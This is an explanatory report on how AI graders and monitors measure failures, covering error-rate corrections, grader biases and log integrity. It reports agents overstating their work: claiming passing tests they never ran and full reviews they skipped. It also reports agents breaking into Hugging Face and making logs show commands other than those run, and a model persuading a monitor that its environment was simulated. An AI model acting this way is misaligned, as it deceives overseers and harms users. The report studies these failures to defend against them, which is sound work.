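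For a search of old records, the more natural question is how many incidents remain. If m remain and the search catches each one independently with probability s, it misses them all with probability (1 − s)ᵐ. At 95% confidence, a search that finds nothing new rules out two or more remaining incidents if s is 90%, five or more if s is 50%, and only 29 or more if s is 10%.

Anthropic's wider search caught all four known incidents, which is some evidence about s, the probability that the search catches a given incident. If s were below 47%, the search would catch all four less than 5% of the time. But even at 47%, there is about an 8% chance that it would miss four further incidents, so the result is compatible with a handful of undiscovered ones. This estimate may be optimistic, because earlier work had already found the four known incidents and any that remain may be harder to detect.

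A grader can also be much worse at catching one kind of failure than another. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts, on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted repeated claims in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model's reasoning had not mentioned it. It therefore seems sensible to grade each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning.

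### Correcting for false alarms and missed failures

When a grader flags some cases, the raw count is wrong in two ways, because it includes false alarms and omits missed failures. Let f be the share of good cases that the grader wrongly flags. The share of all cases it flags is

r = sp + f(1 − p)

and solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI graders. Suppose a grader that catches 60% of failures flags 400 of 10,000 cases. If it wrongly flags 1% of good cases, the estimated failure rate is 5.1%, but if it wrongly flags 3%, the estimate is only 1.8%. When failures are rare, a small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate can therefore cause a large uncertainty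 in the estimate. Having people check every flagged case removes this problem but doesn't find the failures the grader missed.

Nobody knows s and f exactly, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from cases that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty. If the grader has judged a practically unlimited number of cases, the remaining variance of the estimate is about

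[p² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled good cases. As s approaches f, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes useless, because the grader barely distinguishes failures from good cases. In simulations with 1,000 graded cases and 200 labelled ones, intervals calculated from the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

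An evaluator could instead use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when adding the grader gives a more precise estimate for the same number of labels. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad cases has to be right at least 85% of the time, even when half of all cases are failures. By their formula, a failure rate of 1% requires a grader that is right 99% of the time. None of the seven graders they measured met the condition when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. An older and smaller model did meet it on an easier set of comparisons.

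The correction allows failures to be more or less common in the new cases than in the labelled ones, but it assumes that the grader makes each kind of error at the same rate in both.

### Where the error rates come from

Labelling a random sample is the most direct way to measure s, but the sample may contain hardly any failures. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, people would have to label about a million cases to find 100. Labelling only the flagged cases takes much less work but doesn't measure how many failures the grader missed. A compromise is to label a random sample of the cases the grader did not flag. If people find no failures in 3,000 of these, then at 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the unflagged cases are failures, whatever s is. That bound comes from the human judgements, so having the AI grade more cases does not tighten it.

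People can also misstate the error rates they have measured. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 responses that a grader had also judged. The paper gives the grader's miss rate as 9.6%, or about one violation in ten, but that figure is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses. The other published figures imply about 195 true violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them. They also imply that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the other 75 responses, which is also about 13%, rather than the stated 3.7%.

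If this grader flagged 20% of a new set of responses, the stated rates would give a corrected estimate of 19% violations, while the recalculated rates would give 9%. The paper also describes its raw scores as conservative lower bounds, but with the recalculated rates this is true only when more than half of the responses are violations.

Planting known failures avoids the shortage of rare cases. If a grader catches 59 planted failures out of 59, s is at least 95% for failures of that kind, at 95% confidence, but real failures may be harder to catch. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects in files that AI agents had to review. They checked that a model reported each defect when it saw only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they had removed the problem. An agent that missed a defect could therefore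 probably have found it by looking in the right place. However, this check excludes every defect that the checking model could not recognise, so the catch rate may be too high for real defects. Planted failures also lack the persuasive reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor, unless the testers include some.

### How well graders perform

Graders are often less reliable in realistic use than on the fixed test sets used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits safety graders on 6,442 human-checked responses from tests in which attackers try to get harmful answers out of a model. The graders substantially overestimated how often the attacks succeeded, so an attack could seem to improve just by causing more false alarms. A model can also seem robust because its style of answering leads the grader to miss failures.

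Graders' reliability also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit content such as violence. The study had no correct answers to check verdicts against, so it measured whether graders agreed with themselves and with one another. Disagreement shows that at least one verdict is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, since models often share errors.

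An AI grader's accuracy can depend as much on the wording of its instructions as on the choice of model. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had GPT-6 Astra look for false or unsupported claims in 419 coding agents' reports on their own work. When asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", it scored about 80% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. With instructions based on common types of false claim, it scored 93%. A validation result therefore applies only to the combination of model and instructions tested, and changing either requires a new validation.

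A grader can also reward the wrong features of an answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a program that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly often on some benchmarks. Yang and colleagues note that in one set of those tests, constant answers that were merely persuasive won less than 1% of the time, unlike answers structured to exploit the grader. They also cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to add assurances of success to its output, raising its grades without making its predictions more accurate.

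Graders may favour their own outputs or those of closely related models. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures by other companies' models but only 50% of its own. An evaluator who uses the 80% figure to correct the grader's results on its own outputs will report only five eighths of the true failure rate. To check for this, evaluators can have models from two companies grade the same human-labelled outputs from both, and see whether each grader misses more failures by its own company's model.

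A grader may have taken part in the events it judges. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that the model the investigators used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the incident. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. Having another company's model also read the transcripts would have reduced this risk but not eliminated it.

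### Models that draft and review assurance cases

Assurance cases can also be too long for people to review thoroughly. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues mention in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that an air traffic control case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Researchers have had models draft whole safety cases, fill in standard argument templates and suggest defeaters. Graydon and Lehman (2025) critically reviewed such work and concluded that it was too early to say whether models could do these tasks.

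Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published assurance cases. The models applied four criteria: whether a reader can connect the claims to their evidence, whether the structure is correct, whether the text is clear and complete, and whether the argument withstands criticism. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

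The models' individual marks agreed about as often as chance would produce, even though their average marks were roughly similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (inadequate). Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

One of the cases, for an infusion pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, included an unsupported claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the risk of overinfusion. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini both flagged this gap, but Gemini also wrongly flagged the claim about underinfusion, apparently because the case used the label "G3" for both claims. All four models missed some unsupported claims. A team does not need an AI model for this check, because an ordinary program could find every claim with nothing beneath it in a diagram.

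Instructions again made a large difference. One of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, with 1 as the best mark. Reviews averaged 2.9 to 3.6 with plain instructions and about 2.0 to 2.5 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. These ratings do not show how many flaws the models missed, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. A more informative experiment would insert known flaws, such as a test report for the wrong software version, into sound cases and count how many the models find.

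An AI grader with an unknown error rate is better suited to finding doubts about a case than to certifying that it is sound. In a safety case for part of Baidu's driverless car software, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the same operating logs were cited as evidence for one claim about design and another about operation, and might not cover both. An engineer can check this by reading the logs, and the team loses only a little time if the doubt is mistaken.

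Checking a model's doubts takes time, however. If a model produces 100 doubts, each takes half an hour to check and five are justified, the team spends ten hours for every real flaw. That is worthwhile for a reactor, but a team that sees 95 mistaken doubts may start to dismiss new ones without checking them.

How strongly a model's verdict of "sound" supports a case depends on the model's miss rate, as with a transcript search that finds nothing. If the model flags half of all unsound cases and no sound ones, a "sound" verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If it flags 99% of unsound cases, the ratio is 100. Readers can't tell how much weight to give the verdict unless the miss rate has been measured.

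The software tool that Bloomfield and colleagues describe would suit this division of work, because it treats a claim as unsupported while a doubt about it is open. A team could let a model open doubts but require a person to close them. Yu and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too much on the model and review less thoroughly. Asking reviewers to write down their own doubts before they see the model's would help prevent this.

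### False test reports

Graders and human reviewers both depend on the record of what happened, and AI agents now write much of that record. In the same study of coding agents, Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). A report counted only if the records contradicted or failed to support something it claimed, so omitting a test was not enough on its own.

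In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

A report can also exaggerate how much the agent examined. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a decision on whether to release a payments service. They counted a file as examined if the agent had read even one line unique to it. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unexamined in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent misleadingly claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects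 about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Some other experiments found much less misreporting. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could check. Across all four agents in the study, the researcher still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of completion. In one of these, the agent reported that its single test passed, but the code failed all three of the researcher's hidden tests. An accurate test report can therefore still give a false impression of the program.

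*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts the runs in which an agent claimed passing tests without running any. It also checks whether agents take a shortcut and report the job as done. Most of the 14 configurations never did this in 12 runs, but an agent that does it a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs. The tasks used small repositories, while Smyth and colleagues asked for long reviews in which skipping files saves a lot of work. This may explain much of the difference in results.

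### Logs, reruns and the identity of the tested system

The most basic safeguard is to judge an agent by its raw logs rather than by its summary. Smyth and colleagues could see which files an agent had opened without relying on the agent or a grader, because the logs contained the output of every tool. They used a grader only to decide what the agent's report claimed.

Logs also need protection from the systems they record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. They developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. noze recommends keeping the record where the observed system cannot reach it, for example by having a separate machine log each command as it runs.

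Another party can also rerun the tests. For ordinary software, this takes little effort and exposes an agent that falsely claimed a pass, provided the second party starts from a clean copy of the code and the original tests. A rerun does not reveal that a test is too weak or checks for the wrong answer. An AI model's results vary from run to run, so a second evaluator has to compare failure rates instead of expecting identical results.

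A rerun also requires knowing exactly what the first evaluator tested. For a pump, the software version and hardware configuration may be enough. For an AI agent, the record should include the model version, its instructions and tools, any filters, its internet access, and the grader's version and instructions. The record should describe the actual setup. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access, so a record copied from them would have been wrong too. A short test at the start of each run, such as trying to reach an outside address, would have exposed the error.

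Outside investigators can check much of this if a company gives them enough access. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's findings. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which the two can agree to extend. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Access to more transcripts matters because the July search missed an incident in transcripts it did not cover, and an investigator given only the transcripts Anthropic had searched would have missed it too.
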